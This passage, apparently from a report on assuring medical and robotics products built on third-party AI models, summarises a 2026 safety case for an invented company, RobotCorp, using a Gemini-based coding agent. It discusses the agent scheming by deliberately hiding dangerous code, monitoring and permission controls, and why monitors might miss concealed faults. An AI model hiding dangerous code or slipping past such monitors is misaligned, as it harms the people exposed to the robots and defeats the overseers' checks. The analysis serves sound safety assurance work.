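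The tests in the plan might also miss a new kind of behaviour. The next model might, for example, start to leave out remarks that could embarrass the patient and still pass all three tests. The FDA is considering a range of controls for different changes, from a note in the maker's internal quality records to authorisation before the change. A regulator might reasonably let a maker use the plan for minor updates but ask for a new assessment when the provider replaces the whole model. This approach would still depend on the product maker knowing which kind of change the provider had made, and an unannounced change wouldn't trigger the plan.

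### RobotCorp's safety case

A product maker may have to decide whether to use a model before it has the evidence it wants. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through such a decision for an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people in places such as car factories. The chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. A team of four spent 12 weeks on the case, playing the company's safety experts and the person who had to decide. They considered harm from the agent's mistakes and from scheming, such as deliberately hiding dangerous code.

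The team first tried to reuse Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme, treating it as a safety case for a component. This didn't work, partly because critics had raised objections that nobody had answered. DeepMind had also made the argument for use inside Google, where it could assume Google's own oversight, which a customer buying the model doesn't get. Finally, outside reviewers had interpreted DeepMind's "severe harm" as losses above $1 billion, which was too high a threshold for RobotCorp because it wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

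The team then built a case around what RobotCorp could control. It limited the agent to the product development team. The system it would assure included the model as RobotCorp had configured it, the permissions RobotCorp gave it, the monitoring of its code, and changes to the robots that would help them withstand bad code. The system excluded the base model as Google supplied it. The argument relied on the base model but did not try to show that it was safe. The claim would be valid for three months, and if RobotCorp moved to Gemini 2.6, it would have to revalidate the system before the agent could add code to the product again.

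This is a sensible way to proceed without the provider's help. RobotCorp can test whether its checks stop dangerous code from reaching a robot, even though it can't examine every way Gemini might go wrong.

But leaving the base model outside the boundary makes the controls harder to justify. Suppose RobotCorp wants no more than one in 10,000 of the agent's changes to put dangerous code into a robot. If the provider could show that at most one change in 100 was dangerous, the controls would need to stop 99 out of 100 dangerous changes, and 300 trials without a failure would support that claim. Without the provider's evidence, RobotCorp would have to assume that any change might be dangerous, and would need 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the planted faults in its trials might be easier to detect than code from an agent that was trying to hide something.

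Barrett and colleagues had not gathered evidence that the new controls worked, and they left several objections open. The agent might act faster than its overseers could respond, and the controls might all fail for the same reason. They did not derive their target of one in 10,000. Revalidation would protect RobotCorp when the version number changed, but perhaps not if the provider altered the model without changing the number. They also point out that withdrawing the agent's permissions doesn't remove the code it has already written from shipped products.

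The team therefore stopped asking whether RobotCorp could deploy the agent and asked instead whether the company should invest in better controls and more evidence, so that it could decide about deployment later. An incomplete safety case can support that smaller decision, although the team hadn't compared the cost of the controls with the benefits of the agent.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that model providers should supply safety cases for their models as components. These would include the conditions of use, known ways the model can fail or be attacked, and capability results for a named configuration. An argument that the model was incapable of the harm in any setting would be especially useful to customers, but Barrett and colleagues doubt that providers can still make this argument for the most capable models after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. They also know of no provider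 that has shown its model to be aligned well enough to cause no harm in any setting.

RobotCorp's approach would suit the consultation writer less well. A robot company can hold back new code until its checks are done, but a doctor wants to file the note before the next patient comes in. The maker of the consultation writer can therefore rely less on slow, careful checks to compensate for an unknown model, and depends more on knowing how often the model gets a dose wrong.
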